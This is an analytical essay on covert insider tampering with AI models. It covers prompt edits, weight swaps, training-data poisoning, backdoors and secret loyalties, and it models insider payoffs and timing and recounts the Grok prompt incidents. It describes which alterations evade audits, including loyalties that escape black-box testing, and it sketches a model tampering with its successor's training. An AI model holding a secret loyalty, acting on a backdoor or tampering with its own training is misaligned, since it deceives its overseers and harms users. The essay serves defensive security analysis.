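# How the Durability of a Covert AI Model Alteration Affects Insider Incentives and Security Priorities

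## What an insider can alter in a model, and how long each change lasts

A covert alteration of an AI model is a secret, unauthorised change to the model's behaviour or to something that determines it. An insider is anyone with legitimate access to an AI company's systems, from a contractor to the chief executive. Insiders could, for example, edit the model's standing instructions, replace the model in service with another, or corrupt the data used to train the next model. Some of these changes might last only days, while others could outlast the model and pass into its successors.

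In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) argue that companies and governments have given this danger too little thought compared with model theft. They rate an insider attack as moderately likely because the threat of prosecution deters people, but an insider already has the access that an outsider would have to gain. They worry about both executives, who can often override security controls and explain unusual access as a business need, and junior engineers, who handle training data and weights directly and attract less notice.

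### How a company makes and runs a model

A language model consists mostly of weights, which are numbers set during training that together determine how it responds to text. In pre-training, the company has the model predict each next word or word fragment in a very large body of text. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to improve later ones. The resulting base model knows a great deal but makes a poor assistant. Post-training shapes its behavior. The company trains it to imitate good answers and to prefer better answers over worse ones, and rewards it for solving problems whose solutions a program can check. Throughout both stages, engineers save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at a given moment. They can use a checkpoint to resume training after a crash or as the starting point for a different model.

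Frontier companies publish little about this process, so the clearest view comes from an open model. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released the data, code and checkpoints for every stage of a model with 32 billion weights. Pre-training and the two shorter stages after it took about 47 days on up to 1,024 processors. Post-training took about nine days, much of it spent on repeated runs with different settings and on testing the checkpoints. The team used its base models to make one model that reasons at length before it answers, another that answers directly, and a further set for research. After the first release, they continued their best training run for another 21 days and published the result as a new model. A frontier model is far larger and its timetable will differ, but building several models from one base is common practice, so a flaw in a base model can pass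 into every model built from it.

After training, the company loads the weights onto servers and usually adds a system prompt, a text of standing instructions that the model reads before each conversation. Together with the surrounding software, the weights and system prompt make up the live system that answers users. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, starts every conversation in its own apps with a system prompt that it revises periodically, according to its *System prompts*. Those revisions do not affect products that developers build with Claude through its programming interface.

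The system prompt can noticeably change a model's behavior. Anthropic (2026) tested whether Claude Sonnet 5.5 acknowledges other points of view on political topics. The model scored 60.2% on claude.ai, where the system prompt asks for even-handedness, and 41.4% through the API with no added instructions.

### Four places for an alteration

| Place | Who can see it | How soon it acts | How precisely an insider can aim it | What undoes it | How long it can last |
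|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Staff who edit or review it; the public, where the company publishes it | From the next conversation | Closely, in plain words, at a topic or a product | Deleting the line | Days if someone notices; otherwise until a rewrite drops it |
| Weights in service | Nobody can read them, but staff can compare them with the approved copy | As soon as the altered copy starts answering users | Closely, if the substitute behaves as intended | Restoring the approved copy | Until the next replacement, a year or two at most, unless later training starts from the altered copy |
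| Post-training data | The teams that build and check the datasets | After a training run and a release: weeks or months | Fairly closely, though effects can spill over | Removing the data and repeating post-training from a clean checkpoint | The model's time in service, and longer if later models reuse the data or the weights |
| Pre-training data | Many people in principle, sometimes outsiders too; nobody reads all of it | Months | Poorly | Removing the data and training again from the start | As long as the company uses that base model, or trains new ones on the same data |

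An honest mistake gives some idea of how a prompt change behaves. On 16 April 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming tool, to make the model less wordy. Combined with other prompt changes, the instruction hurt the quality of the code, and the company withdrew it on 20 April, after it had affected three models. InfoQ (2026) reported that the instruction had passed weeks of internal testing and that only broader tests afterwards revealed a 3% drop in quality. Anyone on the team could read the instruction, but nobody foresaw its effect. A secret instruction might well have lasted longer, since the company knew it had added this one.

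The risk that a change to a model's weights will be discovered depends heavily on how the change is made. Banerjee and Aarne give low priority to crude tampering with the weights, because developers routinely save checkpoints and record how well each one predicts text, so sudden damage stands out. This reasoning applies less to a careful change that leaves general performance intact. Banerjee and Aarne are more concerned about a swap, in which someone replaces the legitimate model with a separately trained one. Their preferred defence is a checksum, a short code computed from a file, which will almost certainly change if even one weight does. A company that signs the checksum of the approved checkpoint can check at any time whether the model in service is the one it approved.

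If nobody checks, a swapped model could in principle stay in place until the company retires it. The dates in Anthropic's *Model deprecations* give a rough maximum for how long that could be. Counting from the date in each model's name, Claude Opus 4.1 lasted 12 months and Claude Haiku 3 lasted about 25 months.

Changes to training data take longer to have any effect. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* gives January 2026 as the end of the training data and 9 June as the release date. For the next version, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* gives June and 1 September. The newest data therefore reached users in roughly two to five months, and older data took longer.

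Data poisoning, which means planting training examples that make a model misbehave, is also harder to aim, at least in pre-training. Banerjee and Aarne call it "spray and pray" at that stage because the attacker cannot be sure that the examples will survive filtering, enter the training run or have the intended effect. An insider who knows the filters faces less of this uncertainty, but still some. Post-training data is mostly private, so poisoning it usually requires inside access, and Banerjee and Aarne think companies probably vet it less strictly than text from the open web.

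### How an alteration reaches a later model

An alteration can outlive the model in which it first appears by four routes.

- A company may reuse a dataset: Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 all have training data up to January 2026, according to Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, which suggests shared data without proving it.
- It may reuse a checkpoint, as the Olmo team did when it extended a finished training run into a new release.
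- It may train a new model on text that an earlier model wrote, and so pass on habits that the earlier model had picked up.
- Finally, a model that helps to train its successor could tamper with that training itself, a possibility that Banerjee and Aarne expect to become realistic as companies hand more AI research to their models.

The first three routes are part of how companies ordinarily build models and need no further action from the insider, who may have left the company by then. The fourth differs because the altered model would do the insider's work.

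### Durability, reach, reversibility and detectability

The word "serious" can refer to any of four properties of an alteration. Durability is how long the alteration keeps its effect through updates, retraining and new model generations. Reach is how many models and users it affects. Reversibility is how easily the company can undo it, and detectability is how likely someone is to find it in a given period.

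A change's reach, durability, reversibility and detectability do not rise and fall together. Anthropic's April instruction had considerable reach and hardly any durability. A line in a system prompt is among the easiest changes to reverse, yet it could stay in place for a year if nobody looked. Poisoned post-training data might have a very durable effect but only on one minor product. Durability and detectability also interact, because an alteration works only until routine replacement removes it or somebody finds it. A change that could survive three generations of models is therefore worth little to the insider if somebody finds it within two weeks.

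Reversing an alteration does not undo what it has already done. Banerjee and Aarne open with an invented scenario set in 2028, in which a poisoned coding model plants subtle weaknesses in American software. The company discovers the problem after nine months. By then banks, contractors and government agencies have built the model's code into their systems, and they can no longer tell the safe code from the unsafe, so they must rewrite years of work. The damage can outlast the alteration in any model whose output people keep.

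How easily an alteration can be detected depends on the method used. A fingerprint check would expose a swapped model at once, but questioning a model may reveal nothing. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained models to favour a particular actor under specific conditions. According to Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, auditors with a realistic level of access, who could study only the models' behaviour, failed to distinguish them from unaltered ones. Direct questioning never exposed the loyalty, even when the auditors knew its broad outline.

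### Finding the effect, the cause and the person

A developer can notice that a model behaves oddly long before learning why, and finding out who is responsible is harder still. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an accidental case. In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, staff measured a 175% rise in ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin". The change seemed harmless, and the cause emerged only months later, after GPT-5.4 had made the habit more obvious. An optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, and the training reward for that personality had favoured answers that mentioned such creatures. The habit then spread to answers outside the personality, and OpenAI found many examples of it in the later training data for GPT-5.5.

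GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool's prompt to keep the creatures out. This addressed the effect without removing its source from the weights.

The Claude Code episode was also confusing because the April instruction was one of three changes that each affected different users at different times, and together they looked like a general, patchy decline. The company began investigating complaints in early March, before the instruction existed, and at first could not reproduce the faults in its own use of the product or in its tests.

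Nobody had planted anything in either case, so neither company had to find a culprit. After a deliberate alteration, a company that repairs the model without identifying the insider leaves that person free to try again. To identify the insider, the company would need a provenance record, which shows where data or weights came from and who changed them. This record is reliable only if it is protected from the people it covers, including executives, so Banerjee and Aarne call for tamper-proof logs.

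### Backdoors and secret loyalties

The behaviour an alteration produces is a separate matter from where the insider puts it. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular signal, such as a certain phrase, is present. A secret loyalty is broader. Kwon and colleagues define it as a model's orientation towards advancing a specific actor's interests, instilled intentionally and not disclosed to the model's operators, auditors or users. The actor, which they call the principal, could be a state, a company or an executive.

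The abstract of their conference paper, *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, leaves the word "intentionally" out of the definition. Under that looser wording, an accident could qualify, such as Grok 4's tendency to consult Elon Musk's views, which xAI called unintended. The stricter definition is more useful for thinking about insiders because they act on purpose.

Kwon and colleagues classify secret loyalties by activation breadth and action-space breadth. Activation breadth is the range of circumstances in which the loyalty operates. It may activate only on a narrow trigger, such as a password, or the model may assess every interaction for a chance to help the principal. Action-space breadth is how freely the model chooses what to do. It may carry out one fixed act, such as inserting a specific weakness into code, or decide for itself what would best serve the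 principal. A loyalty that is narrow on both dimensions closely resembles an ordinary backdoor. Researchers have already built narrow loyalties, but Kwon and colleagues treat it as an open question whether current methods can produce broad ones.

Backdoors and secret loyalties can overlap. A loyalty activated by a password gives defenders a trigger to search for, as a backdoor does, but *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* points out that once active, such a model pursues a goal instead of repeating a set response. A loyalty that needs no password has no fixed trigger to find. A fixed response may also stop being useful when the products around the model change, whereas a model that chose its own means could adapt, provided that the loyalty survived retraining.

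An insider's change to the live system takes effect at once and goes where the insider points it, but the company can remove it with a single edit or by restoring a file. A change to training data may take months to reach anyone and may miss its target, yet it can spread through a whole family of models and be very expensive to remove. The company therefore has to decide whether to guard first against the slower change, which can do more harm, or the faster one, which is more likely to work.

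## What a lasting change is worth to an insider, and what it risks

The alteration a company should guard against first depends partly on which one an insider would choose. A lasting change looks more attractive because it benefits the insider for longer. But it also gives investigators more time to find it, and the insider cannot quietly take it back once it has gone through a training run. A short calculation can show how the longer benefit compares with the added risk, even though nobody has good measurements for the inputs.

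### The expected value of an alteration

Suppose that an alteration brings the insider a benefit b for every year that it works, in whatever units the insider cares about. It works with probability p and begins to act after a delay of d years. Ordinary updates remove it at a yearly rate m. Investigators find it and trace it to the insider at a yearly rate q, and the insider then loses L, which covers everything from a job to several years of freedom. The discount rate r measures how much less a benefit is worth to the insider the later it arrives. The expected value of the alteration is then:

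V = [p·b·e^(−(r+m+q)d) − q·L] / (r+m+q)

The rates are easier to read as waiting times. A rate of 0.5 a year means an average wait of two years, and a rate of 50 a year means an average wait of about a week.

The first term adds up the benefit from time d onwards. At time t the alteration is still in place with probability e^(−(m+q)t), and a benefit at that time is worth e^(−rt) times the same benefit today, so the total is p·b·e^(−(r+m+q)d)/(r+m+q). The penalty is a similar sum, but it starts on the day of the alteration and contains neither p nor d, because investigators can catch someone whose change has not yet taken effect or never will.

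For a change that is certain to work and acts at once (p = 1, d = 0), V simplifies to (b − qL)/(r+m+q). A more durable change has a smaller m, which appears only in the denominator, so durability magnifies the insider's gain or loss but cannot turn one into the other. Suppose b = 20, r = 0.1 and q = 0.5. If L is 10, cutting m from 1 to 0.1 raises V from 9.4 to 21.4. If L is 50, the same cut lowers V from −3.1 to −7.1.

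The table shows worked examples of a quick change to a system prompt and a slow change to training data. All values are invented, with b = 20 and r = 0.1 throughout.

| Case | p | d | m | q | L | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt change, traced in about a week | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 0.2 | +0.2 |
| Data change, traced in two years on average | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 10 | −1.4 |
| Data change, traced in four years on average | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 10 | +1.7 |
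| Data change as in the row above, but traceable even after its removal | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 10 | −2.5 |

The insider gains very little from the prompt change because it lasts about a week and the penalty is certain to come eventually. Once L exceeds 0.4, the insider expects a net loss. The data change works less than a third of the time and takes six months to take effect, yet it can be worth far more to the insider if investigators are slow. The insider breaks even when q is about 0.37, which corresponds to an average wait of 2.7 years.

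The last row drops the basic formula's assumption that an update that happens to remove the alteration also ends the insider's risk. If the company keeps provenance records that let investigators trace an alteration after it has gone, updates no longer protect the insider, and the penalty term becomes qL/(r+q). The data change then loses money at a q of 0.25, and would still lose money if investigators took about seven and a half years on average to trace it. This assumes that they keep looking at the same rate after the model is retired, which is optimistic because a company has little reason to study a model that nobody uses.

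Finding an alteration also helps the defender much less than finding it and identifying the insider. If the company discovers an alteration but cannot attribute it, the insider loses only the remaining benefit, so this case belongs with ordinary removal in the formula's m term. Suppose the company takes two years on average to find the data change but identifies the insider only half the time. The value to the insider is then +0.9, compared with −1.4 if the company identified the insider every time it found the change.

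Modest changes to the invented numbers flip the sign of the result, so we cannot use the formula to determine which alteration real insiders would prefer. It does show which quantities matter, and one of them, the difference in L between the two kinds of change, needs justification.

### Why L is smaller for a reversible change, and when it is not

The result depends on the fiftyfold difference in L, which the table sets at 0.2 for the prompt change and 10 for the data change. If L were 10 for both, the prompt change would be worth −9.6.

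Two considerations support a lower figure. First, a company can delete a line from a prompt in minutes, so a change that lasted a week has usually done less harm than one that shaped a whole model, and there is less to punish or to claim in damages. Second, a prompt change is easier to pass off as a mistake. Companies do add harmful instructions in good faith, as Anthropic did with its programming tool in April 2026, so one clumsy sentence is weak evidence that its author meant harm.

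Tampering with training data is harder to explain away. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* notes that a deliberate insertion leaves traces in logs, datasets and the history of code changes that an accident of training does not. An employee could claim that the suspicious data leaked from a legitimate research project, but the article concludes that this explanation would probably not survive scrutiny. It also notes that a hidden loyalty might not be incriminating enough by itself to justify heavy penalties. Models can pick up odd habits without tampering, so if a model seems fond of one employee, the company may have reason to study the model but not enough evidence to accuse the employee.

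The assumption fails in several situations. An instruction to favour a named person is written in plain words, so it is stronger evidence of intent than most poisoned data would be. A week can be long enough for serious harm if the model writes code that customers keep or advises someone on an irreversible decision. An insider who tries to hide a change also gives up the excuse that it was a mistake.

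A case from outside AI illustrates the last point. Michael Thomas managed IT at ClickMotive, a web-hosting company, and was angry that it had fired a friend. Over one weekend he deleted more than 600 files, disabled backups and interfered with the company's alerts. ClickMotive repaired everything for just over $130,000. The appeals court's opinion, *United States v. Michael Thomas* (Costa, 2017), recounted testimony that the acts did not resemble even a novice's mistakes. An innocent explanation was even harder to accept because Thomas had entered the office with a colleague's credentials, left a resignation letter there, and timed the worst fault to appear afterwards.

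### What the law adds to the risk

Banerjee and Aarne say that an insider who is caught mainly faces criminal prosecution, but also civil liability. They think the US Economic Espionage Act, which protects trade secrets, clearly applies when a foreign government is involved. Prosecutors would probably bring other cases under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. But Banerjee and Aarne know of no case that has tested whether this law covers employees who subvert a model using access their company gave them.

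The statutory penalties are heavy. The Congressional Research Service's *Cybercrime and the Law* (2023) gives a maximum of one year in prison for a first offence of intentionally damaging a computer. This rises to ten years if the offence causes a loss of at least $5,000 within a year, damages ten or more computers, or affects one that the federal government uses for national defence. An AI company could easily spend $5,000 investigating a tampered prompt, although courts disagree on whether such costs count as a loss when the service was never interrupted. The company also runs its models on far more than ten machines. Even a brief alteration might therefore qualify for the longer sentence, which is another reason to doubt that L is always small for a reversible change.

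Prosecutors would have to prove that the insider acted knowingly and intended to cause damage, so a believable claim of error is a real defence. The insider could also argue that they had permission. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), which involved a police sergeant who had searched a police database for personal profit, the Supreme Court held that people do not break the law's rules on access by obtaining information they are entitled to see, whatever their motive. The Congressional Research Service suggests that this may leave a gap in how federal law treats insiders.

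That ruling was about obtaining information, and the rule on intentional damage is different. Thomas had argued that an employee whose job came with full access and sometimes required deleting files could not be guilty of unauthorised damage. The appeals court disagreed, holding that the law forbids any particular act of damage that the employer has not permitted, whatever else the employee is allowed to do. The statute defines damage as any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information, which seems broad enough to cover a secretly altered model.

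The law is therefore less uncertain than it first appears, but it is not settled. The court's rulings bind only the federal courts in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, while the leading American AI companies are mostly in California. Thomas's conduct was also blatant, whereas a covert change to training data would look much like the edits an engineer makes every day as part of the job. A jury would have to decide that one edit among thousands was both forbidden and meant to do harm.

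Sentences have been much lower than the maximum. Thomas was sentenced to the four months already spent in custody and three years of supervised release, and was ordered to repay about $131,000. Davis Lu, a software developer in a similar case, was sentenced to four years in August 2025, according to the Justice Department's *Chinese National Who Deployed "Kill Switch" Code on Employer's Network Sentenced*.

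The closest case from a leading AI company involved theft. In January 2026, a jury convicted former Google engineer Linwei Ding on seven counts of economic espionage, which carries up to 15 years in prison, and seven of stealing trade secrets (Justice Department, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*). In August, the judge threw out part of the conviction (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). Although Ding had founded an AI company in China and applied to a talent programme sponsored by the Chinese government, the judge found that the evidence did not establish that Ding knew or intended the thefts to benefit that government (Business Today, 2026). Ding was sentenced to one day less than 12 months for the remaining counts and is appealing. Intent could be even harder to prove when the only evidence is a change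 in how a model behaves, rather than thousands of stolen pages.

Punishment also comes late. Lu's code was crashing the company's systems by early August 2019, six years before he was sentenced. At a discount rate of 0.1, a penalty six years away weighs only 55% as much as an immediate one, and for an impatient person it weighs far less. But the prison term is only part of L. Staff at a leading AI company also have careers, and often shares, that they could lose within days.

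Longer prison sentences and better tracing can partly substitute for each other as deterrents. In the third row of the table, where the data change is worth +1.7, doubling L lowers that value to −1.3 and doubling q lowers it to −1.4. The defender should prefer better tracing, because faster tracing also shortens the life of any alteration made by someone who ignores the threat of prison.

### Acting now or waiting

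So far b has been constant, but for many purposes the value of influence over a model varies from week to week. A week of control during an election or a military crisis could be worth more than years of control in ordinary times, and an insider who understands this may wait.

In *Timing of cyber conflict* (2014), the political scientist Robert Axelrod and his colleague Rumen Iliev studied this kind of choice for states that hold a secret way into a rival's computers. They call any such means a resource, and they expressly include an insider. In their model, the attacker knows the current stakes but only the probabilities of future stakes. They describe a resource by two probabilities. Stealth, S, is the chance that it will still be usable in the next period if the attacker uses it now. Persistence, P, is the chance that it will still be usable then if the attacker does not use it now.

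The attacker sets a threshold T and uses the resource whenever the current stakes, s, reach it. If G(T) is the average gain on those occasions, and w is the value today of one unit of gain a year from now, the value V of the resource satisfies:

V = Pr(s ≥ T)·[G(T) + w·S·V] + [1 − Pr(s ≥ T)]·w·P·V

The first part covers the years in which the attacker acts, and the second covers the years of waiting. Solving for V gives:

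V = Pr(s ≥ T)·G(T) / [(1 − w·P) + Pr(s ≥ T)·w·(P − S)]

The best threshold is the one that makes V largest. In Axelrod and Iliev's example, the roll of a fair die sets the stakes each year, w is 0.9, and stealth is half of persistence. If persistence is 0.1, the attacker should act at any stakes, since the resource will probably be gone next year. At a persistence of 0.8, the attacker should wait for a 3 or higher, and at 1.0 for a 4 or higher. Stealth has the opposite effect. With persistence fixed at 0.8, raising stealth from 0.1 to 0.8 lowers the best threshold from 3 to 1, because an attacker who can expect to use the resource again has little reason to save it.

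An attacker also has more reason to wait when the stakes are occasionally enormous. If the six faces are worth 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, with persistence at 0.8 and stealth at 0.4, the formula gives a best threshold of 8, so the attacker waits for one of the top three faces instead of the top four. If the stakes never vary, the attacker gains nothing by waiting and should use the resource as soon and for as long as possible.

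Permission to edit a system prompt fits this model well. Until the insider makes an edit, there is nothing to find, so persistence is roughly the chance of still having the same job and access next year. Stealth is close to zero if someone will notice the edit within a week. With persistence at 0.9, stealth at zero and the doubling stakes, the best policy is to wait for one of the top two faces. If the insider waits for a week when influence is worth ten times the usual rate, so that b is 200, the value of the prompt change rises from the +0.2 in the earlier table to +3.8, more than any of the data changes listed there.

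Corrupting training data fits the analogy less well, because an insider has to do it months before it can have any effect, without knowing what the stakes will be by then. A backdoor partly solves this problem, since someone can wait for a suitable moment to send the signal that activates it. But a dormant backdoor is less persistent than an unused permission, because it sits inside the model, where retraining can erase it and an audit can find it. A broad secret loyalty fits even less well, because the model itself would have to judge when to act.

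An insider also risks prison, whereas Axelrod and Iliev's attacker mainly risks losing the resource, although they note that political consequences should count in the gain. Subtracting an expected penalty from G(T) raises the best threshold, so fear of punishment may do more to postpone an attack than to prevent it. There are also no good estimates of P and S for models. For software, Axelrod and Iliev could cite findings that attacks exploiting previously unknown flaws lasted 312 days on average, and that other people independently rediscovered only 3–5% of the flaws found in two browsers within three years. Both calculations also use constant yearly rates, which is a simplification because companies replace models one release at a time.

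Real actors do not always wait when the formula implies they should. In 2010, China supplied 97% of the world's rare-earth exports and cut off shipments to Japan in a dispute over a detained trawler captain. Japan released the captain within three days, but Japan and other countries then invested in production elsewhere, and China could not use the same threat again. Axelrod and Iliev judge that China would have done better to save the threat for a more important occasion.

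### Four kinds of insider

Banerjee and Aarne describe insiders as people motivated by ideology, a personal grievance or recruitment by a foreign state, and treat executives as a special case. They leave out people who only want money, arguing that corrupting a model pays poorly for the effort compared with stealing its weights or demanding a ransom. That argument is more convincing for poisoning data than for editing a prompt, which takes almost no effort.

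| Insider | Time horizon | Access | Fear of punishment | Choice that the calculations favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggrieved employee | Days or weeks | That of one job, perhaps about to end | Low while angry | A quick change to the live system |
| Ideologue | Years | That of one job | Low | A data change, if testers would miss it |
| Executive | Years | Very wide, with power to override controls | High, unless the executive can steer the inquiry | A data change |
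| State's recruit | As long as the state wishes | That of one job, with expert help | High for the recruit, lower for the state | A data change, or a live change saved for a crisis |

An aggrieved employee wants an effect soon, which the discount rate, r, reflects. At r = 2, a benefit a year away is worth about a seventh of the same benefit today. The prompt change keeps its value of +0.2, while the better of the two basic data changes falls from +1.7 to −0.4. Axelrod and Iliev's model supports the same conclusion, because a person who expects to lose access has a resource with very low persistence. Lu and Thomas both broadly fit this pattern. Lu began sabotaging the company's systems after a reorganisation had reduced his responsibilities, and left code that would lock out other users if the company disabled his account. Both men delayed part of the damage, but only until they had left or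 lost their access. Removing access before delivering bad news should do more to stop such a person than the threat of a distant sentence, which may do little.

An ideologue would value a model's influence for years and may accept punishment for it. If L falls from 10 to 5, the data change that was worth −1.4 becomes worth +0.9. But a general political slant is hard to conceal. Banerjee and Aarne consider it the least worrying form of subversion because testers can expose it by repeatedly asking about political topics. If testers need six months on average, q is 2, and even an ideologue who puts L at only 1 loses slightly, with V at −0.1. A slant confined to one narrow subject would be harder to find but would also spread less of the ideology. Such ideologues may also be rare. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* argues that hardly anyone both holds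 a deeply unpopular ideology and has the access to put it into a model, whereas most employees of an AI company are self-interested.

Self-interest is the more natural motive for an executive, who also has the most to lose. Suppose L is 50, five times the earlier figure, but the executive's influence over internal inquiries cuts q to 0.05. The data change is then worth +2.8, more than the +1.7 available to an ordinary employee whom investigators trace in four years. A q this low is plausible because, as Banerjee and Aarne point out, senior leaders have power over security controls and may also influence the reviews that are supposed to check them.

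The identity of the principal may protect an executive as well. A model can become loyal to a famous chief executive by accident because the name appears so often in its training data, so such a loyalty is weaker evidence of tampering than loyalty to an obscure engineer. An executive might also argue in court that the change was authorised, which Thomas could not plausibly do, because authorising changes is part of an executive's job.

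Lasting records would hurt an executive more than anyone else in these examples. If investigators can trace the alteration even after its removal, its value to the executive falls from +2.8 to −10. The executive then faces a large L for many years, and routine updates no longer remove the risk. This works only if the records sit in tamper-resistant storage that the executive does not control, and if the executive expects to remain answerable to somebody. An executive who hoped that more capable models would bring enough power to escape punishment might wait for those models.

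A state's recruit differs from the other three because the recruit runs the risk while the state receives most of the benefit. The state can be patient and can supply expertise that the recruit lacks. If that help doubles p to 0.6, the value of the data change rises from −1.4 to +1.7. The recruit faces prison, while the state, according to Banerjee and Aarne, faces diplomatic consequences and possible retaliation. Governments can also penalise others connected with the insider. Hess (2026) reported in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* that the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to Ding in October 2026. Those sanctions fell on Ding's business network, not on the Chinese government.

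For the state, such a recruit is a resource in Axelrod and Iliev's sense. A recruit who does an ordinary job well and alters nothing leaves no trace in the model and may keep the same access for years. The stakes in international affairs also vary widely, which favours waiting for a crisis before having the recruit make a change that takes effect at once. Axelrod and Iliev warn defenders not to judge their own vulnerability by what they see when the stakes are low. A company that finds no tampering with its prompts in a quiet year has learned little about what a recruit with editing rights would do during a war.

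## The case for protecting the live system first

Most insiders would find the live system the easiest part of a model to alter. Editing a system prompt needs no training run and takes effect immediately. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* cites two computer scientists who considered it the natural method for someone who wanted to change a chatbot's output very quickly and did not care about side effects. The article contrasts this with Golden Gate Claude, a 2024 demonstration in which Anthropic made a model constantly bring up the Golden Gate Bridge, which required researchers to find the parts of the network that represented the bridge and then amplify them.

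The other defences also depend on protecting the live system. A company can filter its training data, record where it came from and audit the finished model, but none of that protects users if someone can then put a different model into service. The measures needed are ordinary security engineering, so a company can start on them without waiting for a research breakthrough.

### Plans A, B and C

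Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a rough research note by Tom Davidson, describes three situations that AI companies might be in. In Plan C, a company only audits its trained models for hidden behaviour. In Plan B, it also prevents anyone from swapping a widely used model for one with different weights or a different prompt. Plan A adds a tamper-proof record of all training data.

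In January 2026, Davidson suspected that frontier companies were in Plan C. If so, the easiest way to deploy a secretly loyal model is probably to replace the audited model with one that no auditor has seen. Davidson thinks this could be much easier than a sophisticated poisoning attack. Companies publish little about how they check the models they serve, so outsiders can't easily tell whether they have improved since then.

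Davidson nevertheless suggests giving Plan C only about 5% of additional research effort, compared with 55% for Plan B and 40% for Plan A. These figures divide up machine-learning research, such as work on better audits and data filters, and don't rank the plans by danger. Davidson gives Plan C the highest baseline risk of the three but calls it "a pure infosec problem". Better audits don't help when users receive a model the auditors never examined. For Plan C, machine-learning researchers can at most build demonstration models alarming enough to make companies improve their security.

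Plan B gets the largest share because Davidson expects companies to be in that position if superhuman AI arrives within a few years. If superhuman AI takes longer, capable AI could help build the tracking that Plan A needs. Davidson regards Plan B as a stopgap, so the note supports securing the live system as a first step, but not as a complete solution.

### Two unauthorised edits to Grok

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, provides two well-documented examples. In the first, users noticed in February 2025 that the system prompt of the new Grok 3 included an instruction to ignore all sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin confirmed the change. He said that an employee who had come from OpenAI made the edit without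 asking anyone, believing it would help, and that Musk was not involved.

The company removed the instruction after users pointed it out. Grok 3 launched on 17 February, and The Decoder (2025) reported the removal on 23 February, so the instruction could have affected the new model's users for at most six days.

Users found the change because xAI did not hide Grok's prompt from them, and Babuschkin took the episode as evidence that this openness worked. But eWeek reported that he also admitted code reviewers had missed the change, and said that "people make mistakes". An insider with worse motives could have offered the same excuse, and might have faced consequences just as mild.

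The second edit was much more conspicuous. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed the prompt of the Grok account that replies to users on X, Musk's social network, so that it would give a specific response on a political topic. Grok began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about a baseball player's salary or a picture of a dog. Aric Toler, a New York Times reporter, documented the behaviour that day, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). The behaviour stopped within hours, and someone deleted many of the replies. xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day before explaining the change.

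In its statement, which VentureBeat printed in full, xAI admitted that the edit had circumvented an existing review process. The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, add checks so that employees could not change a prompt without review, and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. It did not name whoever was responsible or, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* pointed out, say what had happened to them.

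The May edit also complicates the claim that an insider can target a prompt change precisely. Grok discussed South Africa under pictures of dogs, which whoever made the edit presumably did not intend. The Decoder suggests that the same edit may have led Grok to question the Holocaust's death toll the next day, because the altered prompt reportedly told the model to distrust mainstream narratives. That wording comes from Grok itself, and chatbots do not reliably report their own instructions. Still, a model can apply an instruction far more widely than an insider intended, even when the instruction names its target plainly.

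### Two failures that nobody planned

Grok failed again in July 2025, this time without an unauthorised edit. According to xAI's account, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), an update to code upstream of the Grok account accidentally restored old instructions at about 11 p.m. on 7 July. These included instructions to reflect the tone of the posts Grok was answering and not to worry about offending people who are politically correct. Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Staff noticed the next morning, but the update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the account.

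Simon Willison, a software developer who follows these prompts closely, at first suspected some lines in the version xAI had published. The company then blamed different lines, and Willison reports in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that one of them appeared nowhere in the history of the published prompts. His diagnosis was sensible, but he had made it from an incomplete copy. He also quotes another developer, Ian Bicking, who doubted that a prompt alone could explain the episode, because he thought a similar tweak would not push other companies' models so far. If Bicking is right, the harm an insider can do with a prompt depends partly on how the company trained the model.

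That same month, users noticed Grok 4 consulting Musk's views by searching for his posts. According to xAI, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, then looked for what xAI or Musk had said in order to align itself with the company. xAI added a line to the prompt telling Grok to rely on its own analysis. If xAI's explanation is right, the prompt contained no instruction to defer to Musk, so comparing it with an approved copy would not have revealed the behavior's cause.

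Grok's behaviour had already been hard to explain from its prompt alone. The Decoder describes tests in April 2025 in which Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation, even though xAI had removed the February instruction and said the prompt had not changed. The company may have adjusted the weights or the surrounding software, but outsiders could not check.

### What became of xAI's promises

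xAI kept the promise to publish prompts, at least for a while. Future of Life Institute's *System Prompt Transparency* (2025), a comparison by a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found in November 2025 that xAI regularly released its prompts. Anthropic also published prompts for its apps, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published none for their leading systems.

The evidence since then is thinner. SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, an undated page on a site that tracks software projects, lists xAI's collection of prompts as a year old and last updated six months earlier, which would put the last update between late 2025 and mid-2026. However, xAI released the code of its programming tool in July 2026, and Willison found the tool's main system prompt in it.

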